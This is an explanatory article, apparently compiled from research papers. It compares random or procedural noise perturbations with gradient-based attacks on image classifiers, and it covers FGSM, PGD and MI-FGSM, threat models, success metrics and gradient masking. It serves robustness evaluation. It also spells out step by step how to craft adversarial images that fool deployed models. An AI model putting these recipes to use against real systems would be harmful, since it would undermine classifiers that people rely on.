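# Noise-based and gradient-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers compared

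## Perturbations, attackers and classifiers

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network today, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, usually so slightly that a person would still name the picture correctly. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. Such attacks predate deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and work on spam filters in 2004. It credits two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective method against neural networks. Attackers now produce perturbations in two broad ways, by generating random or patterned noise or by computing them from the model's gradient. Which works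 better depends on what the attacker knows about the model, how many tries the attacker gets and how success is measured.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) gave a classifier a photograph of a tabby cat, and it assigned the label "tabby" a probability of 0.71. After they added a faint pattern, the top label became "shower curtain" at 0.24, and "tabby" fell to 0.16. The pattern came from a procedural noise function, a short formula of the kind used for textures in computer graphics. The formula contains no information about the classifier or about cats.

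The other way to perturb the same photograph uses the classifier. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the model's answer worse, then shifts all the values slightly in their harmful directions at once. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after the shift. No pixel value changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

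### Gradient, boundary and budget

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Here, x is that list and y is the true label. A classifier f turns x into a vector of probabilities, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). The loss, L(x, y), measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Adding the pattern to the cat picture raised the loss from 0.35 to 1.85.

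Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The input gradient, ∇ₓL(x, y), is the derivative of the loss with respect to x. It contains one number for each pixel value, which is positive where a small increase in that value would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, computes all 150,528 numbers in one backward pass. They are accurate only close to x because the gradient changes as the image changes, so many gradient attacks take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

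A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label. The model would still have labelled the cat a tabby at a probability of 0.16 if the remaining probability had been spread thinly over the other classes. The label changes only when the picture crosses a decision boundary, a surface in the space of all pictures where two classes tie for the highest probability. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, and a simple formula gives the picture's distance from it. DeepFool, one of the attacks that Wiyatno and colleagues describe, extends this idea to neural networks by treating the boundaries around the picture as flat, moving the picture to the nearest one, and repeating until the label changes. The size of the resulting perturbation can be used to measure the model's robustness at that picture.

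An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else, so most experiments fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change they allow. A norm expresses the size of the perturbation as a single number to compare with ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Co and colleagues set ε = 16 in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0–255 pixel scale. A pixel value of 120 can then become anything from 104 to 136, and every value in the image can change by the full 16 at once.

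The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms permit very different changes. Turning one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 255 has an ℓ2 length of 255 but far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 16. Moving all 150,528 values by 16 respects the ℓ∞ limit but has an ℓ2 length of about 6,200. Readers therefore need to know both the norm and the scale to interpret a value of ε. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, state their ℓ∞ budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.062 for the ImageNet pictures and 0.031 for the smaller CIFAR-10 ones. These are roughly 16 and 8 levels out of 255.

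Neither norm measures how visible a perturbation is to a person. Co and colleagues use the ℓ∞ limit as a proxy for keeping the true label unchanged, but they concede that coarse patterns appear more visible than fine ones at the same norm. Perturbations with the same ε may therefore differ a good deal in how easily a person spots them.

The word "noise" can be ambiguous, because a gradient perturbation looks noisy too. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each pixel value up or down by ε according to the sign of the gradient. The random baseline that Co and colleagues used also moves each value by ε, but picks the direction at random. Before any clipping to the valid pixel range, the two perturbations are the same size in both norms and differ only in which values go up and which go down. Mahmood and colleagues use the term "adversarial noise" for the output of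 a gradient method.

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation meant to fool a model on many different images. Universal perturbations computed with full knowledge of a model often have ordered visual patterns. Co and colleagues tried procedural noise as an attack because it resembles these patterns. "Noise-based" therefore describes how a perturbation is generated, from a random draw or a texture formula, rather than how it looks.

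### What the attacker has to work with

A white-box attacker has the target's architecture and trained weights and can compute the input gradient directly. Few outsiders have this access. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

A transfer attack needs the gradient of some model, though not of the target. The attacker takes a surrogate, a second model f′ for the same task whose weights are at hand, and computes the perturbation on that. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of attacks on models with hidden internals, writes the perturbation as

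δ = argmax L(f′(x + z), y), over all z with ‖z‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where p names the norm. The attacker then submits x + δ to the target f. Perturbations can carry over even between quite different architectures; how often they do is an empirical matter, and it varies a lot.

In a query attack, the attacker submits trial inputs to the target model and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) names two well-known methods, ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by finite differences, which means changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Square Attack aims to use fewer queries.

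A no-query attack neither inspects the target nor submits trial inputs to it. *SoK* (2023), a critical review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, calls the matching category "no interactive access" and gives the example of someone trying to get malware past a detector they can't test against first. The simplest case is a single pattern generated from a noise formula and sent straight to the target. A transfer attack can also qualify if its surrogate was built without information from the target. Some attackers, however, train the surrogate on the target's outputs, which requires queries.

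The access an attack requires depends on how the attacker uses the perturbation, so the same noise formula can serve in two kinds of attack. In one experiment, Co and colleagues tried 1,000 patterns of each kind of procedural noise on every image. An attacker who does this and keeps whichever pattern works is making a query attack with up to 1,000 queries. An attacker who submits one pattern without testing it first is making a no-query attack and should expect a lower success rate.

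More common labels are white, grey and black box, but writers disagree on what the last two mean. Co and colleagues call transfer attacks grey-box and query attacks black-box. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reverses these labels because a query extracts information from the victim, while a surrogate gives no direct knowledge of it. Mahmood and colleagues call both black-box. Two success rates labelled "black-box" may therefore come from attackers with quite different information.

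Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. The untargeted attacker raises the loss L(x, y) for the true label y, and the targeted attacker lowers L(x, t) for the chosen label t. An untargeted attack can succeed while doing little harm. ImageNet includes both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, as Wiyatno and colleagues point out, and swapping one for the other counts as a success. Noise drawn without reference to the model is poorly suited to targeted attacks. Co and colleagues did find patterns that pushed many pictures towards a class with a similar texture, such as "window screen", but the pattern limits which classes an attacker can reach.

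### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The experiments repeatedly use two public collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The standard competition version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Researchers crop or rescale these images to the size that a network accepts, often 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. Each contains 3,072 values, compared with 150,528 for an ImageNet image at 224 by 224, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 has far fewer values to change and far fewer possible wrong labels.

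A convolutional network detects patterns in small neighbourhoods of an image and combines them over larger areas. It does this with filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Because the same weights apply everywhere, an edge in one corner produces the same response as an identical edge in another. Each later layer applies its own filters to the feature maps from the layer before.

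The plainest example is VGG-19, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has sixteen convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. One filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, two in succession cover 5 by 5, and three cover 7 by 7. Stacking also needs fewer weights. With C channels going in and out, three such layers need 27C² weights, while a single layer of 7 by 7 filters would need 49C². Along the way, five pooling steps shrink the grid from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7 by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block.

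ResNet-50 and Inception v3 are convolutional networks, like VGG-19. ResNet-50 has fifty layers and adds each block's input to its output, which makes such a deep network easier to train. Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, applies filters of several sizes in parallel. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while VGG-19 and ResNet-50 take 224 by 224.

A vision transformer replaces the stack of sliding filters with a transformer, a design from language processing. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed a transformer pieces of a picture instead of words. Their model, ViT, cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. ViT turns each patch into a token by flattening it into 768 numbers, multiplying these by a learned matrix and adding a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds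 a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and predicts the label from that token's final value.

Self-attention is the step that mixes the tokens. For each token a layer computes three vectors, which the field calls query, key and value (this "query" has nothing to do with query attacks). The layer compares the token's query with every token's key by an inner product, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses the weighted sum of all the values to update the token. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, write the operation as

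Attention(Q, K, V) = Softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. Already in the first layer, then, a change to a patch in one corner can alter the token for the opposite corner, whereas a 3 by 3 filter reaches one pixel to each side.

ViT starts with very little built-in structure for two-dimensional images, so it has to learn spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone, without strong regularization, its accuracy was a few percentage points below that of ResNets of comparable size. It caught up when they first trained it on larger datasets of 14 million to 300 million images.

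Touvron and colleagues' DeiT keeps ViT's architecture but changes the training so that ImageNet provides enough data. Its base version reached 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Some DeiT models were also trained to reproduce the labels given by a convolutional "teacher" network. Touvron and colleagues think such a model probably inherits some of the teacher's built-in assumptions, which makes it less suitable for comparing transformers with convolutional networks.

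Swin departs further from ViT. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes self-attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches, which initially cover 28 by 28 pixels. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can cross the old borders. Between stages, the network merges each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring patches into one. After three merges, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7, as in VGG-19. Swin uses self-attention like ViT, but it works from small neighbourhoods outward much as a convolutional network does, so a result for ViT may not hold for Swin.

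## What counts as a successful attack

Suppose a classifier mislabels 250 of 1,000 test images before any attack and 550 under attack. The evasion rate is the share of all test images that the model gets wrong under attack, here 55%. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right, 45%. The attack success rate covers only the 750 images that the model labelled correctly at first, and it is the share of those that the attack turns into errors. The usual way to estimate it is to subtract the errors that existed already:

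attack success rate ≈ (evasion rate − clean error) / (1 − clean error),

where the clean error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. This gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, or 300 of the 750 images.

The formula assumes that all 250 original errors remain errors, but noise sometimes corrects one. If it corrects 30 of them, 220 original errors remain, so 330 of the 550 are new and the true success rate is 44%. In general, when the clean error rate is c and the noise corrects a share r of the original errors, the formula underestimates the success rate by cr / (1 − c). This matters most for weak noise. If noise fools 25 images and corrects 20 errors, the total rises from 250 errors to 255, so the formula gives 0.7%, while the true rate is 3.3%.

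Robust accuracy converts exactly to success rate if the evaluator keeps counting every original error as an error. Croce and Hein (2020) count this way in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, so an attack that causes no new errors leaves robust accuracy equal to clean accuracy. The success rate is then 1 minus the ratio of robust accuracy to clean accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests had a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, giving an evasion rate of 56.0% and a success rate of 49.5%.

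Researchers disagree on which of these to call the "attack success rate". Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, use a formula that averages over all images, so it is the evasion rate as defined here. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every image whose predicted label changes, even if the original label was wrong. In the example, that includes the 330 new errors, the 30 corrected images and any images that move from one wrong label to another. If there are 100 images in that last group, the rate is 46%.

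Evasion rates measure how often a system errs under attack, which may be what its operator cares about. They are less useful for comparing attacks across models because they include images the model mislabels even without an attack. In the tests by Co and colleagues, a perturbation that did nothing would have had an evasion rate of 29.4% on VGG-19 and 22.3% on Inception v3. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) avoids this problem in its study of how attacks unfold by using 3,000 images per model that the model labels correctly before the attack.

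### One pattern, one draw or the best of many

A success rate for noise also depends on how many patterns the attacker tries on each image. An evaluator can add one fixed pattern to every image, which Co and colleagues call universal evasion, or draw a new pattern for each image. The two rates are the same when averaged over many patterns, but a single fixed pattern may be unusually effective or ineffective. The evaluator can also try N patterns on each image and count the image as a success if any of them causes a misclassification. Co and colleagues call this input-specific evasion, and its success rate can be far higher.

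If a random pattern fools an image with probability p, at least one of N independent patterns fools it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose that, of the 750 correctly labelled images, 450 are never fooled, 1% of patterns fool each of another 225, and 50% of patterns fool each of the remaining 75. Trying one random pattern per image then fools 5.3% of the images on average. The table compares this set with one in which every image has the same 5.3% chance of being fooled by a random pattern.

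| Draws per image | Success rate, images differ | Success rate, images alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 42.0% |
| 100 | 29.0% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 100.0% |

The best-of-N rate therefore can't be calculated from the single-draw rate alone, because it also depends on how sensitivity varies between images. Co and colleagues found that it varies greatly. The gap between the two rates is large in real data too. On Inception v3, their median random-sign pattern had an evasion rate of 27.0%, while for 46.8% of the images, at least one of 10,000 such patterns worked. These figures correspond to success rates of roughly 6% and 32% under the conversion formula.

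Selection can also inflate the reported success rate of a universal pattern. If an evaluator tests 1,000 patterns on a set of images and reports the best one's success rate on those same images, part of that rate is luck. Choosing the pattern on one set of images and scoring it on another removes this bias.

Gradient attacks also get repeated tries. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many small gradient steps within the budget, often from a random starting point, and evaluators commonly restart it several times. Durgule measured robust accuracy with three starts and kept the worst result for each image. In *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a handwritten-digit model's robust accuracy under PGD was 79.6% with one start, 67.4% with ten and 59.8% with a hundred.

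A white-box attacker can test a hundred restarts privately on a copy of the model. A noise attacker without a copy has to submit each of a hundred noise patterns to the target, which uses queries and carries a greater risk of detection. For a no-query attack, only the success rate of a single noise draw is relevant.

### Equal budgets and unequal strength

Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit ε can produce perturbations with very different ℓ2 lengths. Random-sign noise and FGSM both change every pixel value by ε, so across d pixel values their ℓ2 length is ε√d, the largest that the limit permits. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has about 58% of that length. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the attacker has to clip it at ±ε. The clipped noise has about 48% of the maximum length if its standard deviation before clipping is ε/2, and about 72% if it is ε. An experiment that compares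 FGSM with clipped Gaussian noise at the same ε therefore gives FGSM a longer perturbation as well as a better direction, whereas random-sign noise would match FGSM's length.

The choice of ε can also change how attacks rank, since one may do well at a small budget and another at a large one. Cinà and colleagues recommend plotting robust accuracy over a range of ε instead of reporting it at a single value. The area under the curve summarises an attack's strength, but it can't be used to compare models with different clean accuracies.

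Neither norm captures visibility, so some studies add a measure of image quality. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

in decibels, where MSE is the mean squared change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Higher values mean a closer match. Because the MSE is the squared ℓ2 length divided by d, PSNR is the ℓ2 norm in different units. Every pattern that moves all values by 16 has a PSNR of about 24 decibels before clipping to the pixel range, whatever it looks like.

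The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the original and altered images in small windows and averages the results. For one window it is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2κ + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)],

where μ and μ′ are the mean values in the two versions, s² and s′² are the variances, κ is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. Identical windows score 1.

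Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on where the noise falls. With the usual constants for 8-bit images (6.5 and 58.5), random-sign noise of ±16 lowers the score of a perfectly flat window to about 0.19. In a busy window with a variance of 2,500, the same noise lowers the score only to about 0.95. This fits the common experience that grain is more visible in a clear sky than in foliage.

SSIM can still understate how visible patterned noise is. A band wider than the SSIM window might raise every pixel in a flat patch from 120 to 136. This changes the mean but adds no variance, so the score there stays at about 0.99. Yet Co and colleagues describe coarse patterns as more visible at equal norm. A study that matches a gradient perturbation and a coarse pattern by SSIM may therefore not have made them equally visible to people.

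### When the gradient attack itself is broken

A model may survive a gradient attack because no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a gradient attack look weaker than it should. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences presented at one machine-learning conference as robust against white-box attackers, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks, which were adapted to deal with masking, broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences' designers had set.

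Some of the defences contained a step with no usable derivative, such as a non-smooth preprocessing filter. Others randomised the input or the network, so a gradient computed on one run was unreliable for the next. Others ran the image through so many computations in sequence that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

Masking can also come from the loss function. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights the true class's logit by p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class, and weights the other logits by their own probabilities. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, these weights are all close to zero, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying every logit by a large constant produces this effect without changing the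 predicted labels.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Their improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to only 79.67%, so the model seemed almost immune. A targeted version, with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, reduced it to 41.16%.

An attack that uses no gradients can expose such a failure. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps each change that brings the model closer to an error. On the same model, it left a robust accuracy of 47.99%, compared with 79.67% for the cross-entropy attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a query attack at the same budget is probably not working properly. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 16.7% with a single run of Square Attack on the digit model where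 a hundred starts of PGD had left 59.8%.

Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among five warning signs. The others are:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate;
- an unlimited budget doesn't bring success on every image.

If random noise causes a classifier to mislabel images on which white-box PGD fails at the same ε, the most likely explanation is a faulty PGD attack. This doesn't apply to transfer attacks, because their gradient comes from another model and may point the wrong way for the target.

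Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample in which all five checks miss masking. Square Attack may also find only part of the weakness. On another of Croce and Hein's models, robust accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under the targeted gradient attack.

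For this reason, Croce and Hein combined four attacks, including Square Attack, into a standard test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. They tested 49 models with published robustness claims and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13. As Djilani and colleagues point out, AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could fool more images.

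Recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, describes masking in TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training (training a model on attacked images), under certain training settings. It also describes inflated robustness figures for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, when evaluators used flawed gradients and a single cleaning run. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for diverse attacks, adapted to the defence, and a check that each has converged, meaning that further steps no longer help. Durgule, for example, confirmed that the loss had levelled off within the 20 steps used.

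An attack's measured success also depends on the software that implements it. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks from 0 to 100% by how closely they approached the best result of any tested attack across a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10, the same improved PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attributed such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. They also counted every forward and backward pass through the model, so that no attack gained from extra computation.

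A fair comparison between noise and gradient attacks therefore holds these things fixed:

- the target model, including any defence, and the test images;
- the success measure, with the clean error reported beside it;
- the goal, untargeted or targeted;
- the norm, ε and pixel scale, with the ℓ2 length or a visibility measure where the patterns differ;
- the attacker's access to the target;
- the number of tries per image, counting noise draws, restarts and queries, and the rule for choosing among them;
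- the computing budget.

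## How gradient attacks compute a perturbation

FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM approximate the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss L(x + δ, y) without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Checking every δ is infeasible, so all three follow the input gradient. FGSM computes the gradient once, while PGD and MI-FGSM recompute it after every small step. MI-FGSM also keeps a running total of the earlier gradients.

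### FGSM: one step to the edge of the budget

Close to x, the loss is almost linear in the pixel values. With g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y), the first-order expansion is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The first term is fixed, so the attacker has to make the sum as large as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget every pixel value has its own allowance of ±ε, and spending it in one place leaves the other allowances intact. The attacker can therefore settle each value separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Doing this everywhere gives

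δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where the sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|, and no other perturbation within the budget has a larger one. FGSM adds δ to the picture and clips any value that leaves the valid pixel range.

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it moves a pixel value that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it strongly. This is the best linear step only because the ℓ∞ budget limits each value's change separately. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) lists the best linear step for other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget it is εg/‖g‖₂, which moves each value in proportion to its derivative. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total absolute change, the whole budget goes to the single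 value with the largest derivative. In the paper's tests on a 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, FGSM changed 3,071.9 of the 3,072 values on average, while a one-step ℓ1 attack changed one.

A classifier with three pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it computes the score

s = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃

and answers "cat" when s is positive. A picture of a cat has a score of 0.07, and ε is 0.1. The attacker wants to lower the score, so FGSM lowers x₁, raises x₂ and lowers x₃, each by 0.1. The score changes by −0.05 − 0.02 − 0.01 = −0.08 and ends at −0.01, which is no longer a cat. There are eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.1, and they shift the score by ±0.02, ±0.04, ±0.06 and ±0.08, one pattern for each. Only one of the eight lowers it by 0.08, and at this score only that one changes the label. Someone choosing signs at random would hit on it one time in eight, and the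 odds get far worse with 150,528 values.

The best perturbation depends on the choice of norm. In the same example, the FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.173 and shifts the score by 0.08. The best perturbation of that length shifts the score by 0.095, but it changes the first pixel by 0.158, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit.

For a linear score, the expansion is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, which they trained to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of those perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a 0–1 scale. They observe that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the shift is εmn (here 0.1 × 0.267 × 3), so it grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same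 size. They hypothesized that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them.

### Where the single step goes wrong

FGSM uses the slopes of the loss at x to choose a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget. In a neural network, some of those slopes may change sign before the end of the step.

Take two pixel values and let u and v be their changes as fractions of ε, each between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss rises by

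u + 0.5v − 1.5uv.

The last term is the curvature, which makes the effect of raising one pixel depend on the other's value. At the original picture both slopes are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full ε, and the loss does not change (1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0). An attacker who moves each pixel by a quarter of ε at a time, and recomputes the slopes after each move, increases the loss.

| Steps taken | u | v | Rise in loss |
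|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

After the second step, the slope for the second pixel is negative, so the attacker reverses the direction of that pixel's change. The final rise of 2 is the largest possible within the budget.

Real networks show the same weakness. In a linear model, FGSM's effect on the score is proportional to ε, but on ImageNet its evasion rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Dong, Liao and colleagues found in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) that FGSM's white-box success on Inception v3 even fell at large ε, whereas iterative attacks quickly reached 100% and stayed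 there.

### I-FGSM and PGD: many small steps

The simplest fix is to apply FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM), and later papers mostly call it I-FGSM. They changed each pixel value by 1 per step and clipped the result to stay within ε of the original value. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 steps at ε = 16.

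Others set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. But a pixel value then reaches the edge of the budget only if all T steps move it in the same direction. In the two-pixel example, four steps of ε/4 produce a rise of 1, half of what is available, because two steps increase the second pixel's value and the other two undo that.

PGD keeps the small steps and adds a random start. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's robustness. It works as follows:

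1. Add noise to the picture, drawing each value's change uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget: clip any value more than ε from the original, and any value outside the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T steps are done.

In symbols, as in the description of the software library *Torchattacks* (2020),

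x₀ = x + U(−ε, ε), xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))],

where U is the uniform noise and Π the projection. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

Taking small steps lets the attack account for the curvature of the loss, and projection lets the attacker choose the step size α and number of steps T freely. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 or 20 steps of 2 with ε = 8, so a pixel value could in principle move a total of 14 or 40 levels. It can reach the edge of its allowed range, stay there while other pixels change, and move back if the sign of its gradient changes. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that I-FGSM with α = ε/T doesn't need clipping to the budget, whereas PGD does because of its random start and unrestricted step size.

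The random start matters because a curved loss can have several local maxima. The two-pixel example has a second one at u = −1, v = 1, where the rise is only 1 but no small move increases it. With very small steps, about 35% of random starts end there and 65% reach the better corner. Three independent starts would all miss the better corner about 4% of the time. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because restarts explore more widely.

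PGD uses unstructured noise only to set the starting point of its search. In the example, the random start does not change the loss on average, so the gradient steps produce all of the increase. The rest of the procedure is deterministic, so the same start on the same model leads to the same perturbation.

The benefit of restarts on real networks is less clear. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the budget but had very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would find much better maxima, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. The conjecture has not held in every case. On the digit model that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked, restarts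 helped PGD a good deal, and Square Attack still did far better. PGD is a strong test when the gradients are informative, but similar loss values can't establish that they are.

Tao and colleagues show that PGD's sign step is an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel's derivative is divided by its absolute value. Every step is therefore the same length, even where the loss is nearly flat, so the search can jump back and forth across a maximum without settling. Methods with this step rule can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, so PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss within the perturbation budget. This may not matter to an attacker, since changing the label doesn't require the highest loss, but it matters more to an evaluator who wants to conclude from a failed attack that the model is safe.

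A targeted version of any of these attacks steps against the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants the model to output. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability for each picture. Even at fairly small ε, their attack made the model misclassify most ImageNet pictures.

### MI-FGSM: adding momentum

I-FGSM follows whatever the gradient is at the current picture, and from one step to the next a pixel's derivative may keep changing sign. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, smooths this out with momentum, a technique from neural network training. It keeps an accumulated gradient m, which starts at zero, and updates it before each move:

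mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T.

The decay factor μ sets the weight of past gradients, so a gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ. With μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 it sums all the gradients so far with equal weight.

Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm makes the absolute values of its components sum to one. I-FGSM doesn't need this step because taking the sign discards the gradient's scale. This method, however, adds the gradients together before taking the sign, and Dong and colleagues noticed that their scale varied considerably between steps. Without the division, a few large gradients could dominate the total.

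Suppose the rescaled derivative for one pixel over four steps is 3, −1, 2 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it began. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up four times, to the edge of the budget.

Momentum was meant to help transfer attacks. Dong and colleagues argue that two models trained for the same task have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so a surrogate may have small regions of error around a picture that other models lack. I-FGSM greedily follows the current gradient at each step and easily ends up in one of these regions, where the perturbation fits the surrogate too closely. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting in training. Momentum keeps the direction steadier, which moves the picture past such regions towards ones that several models misclassify.

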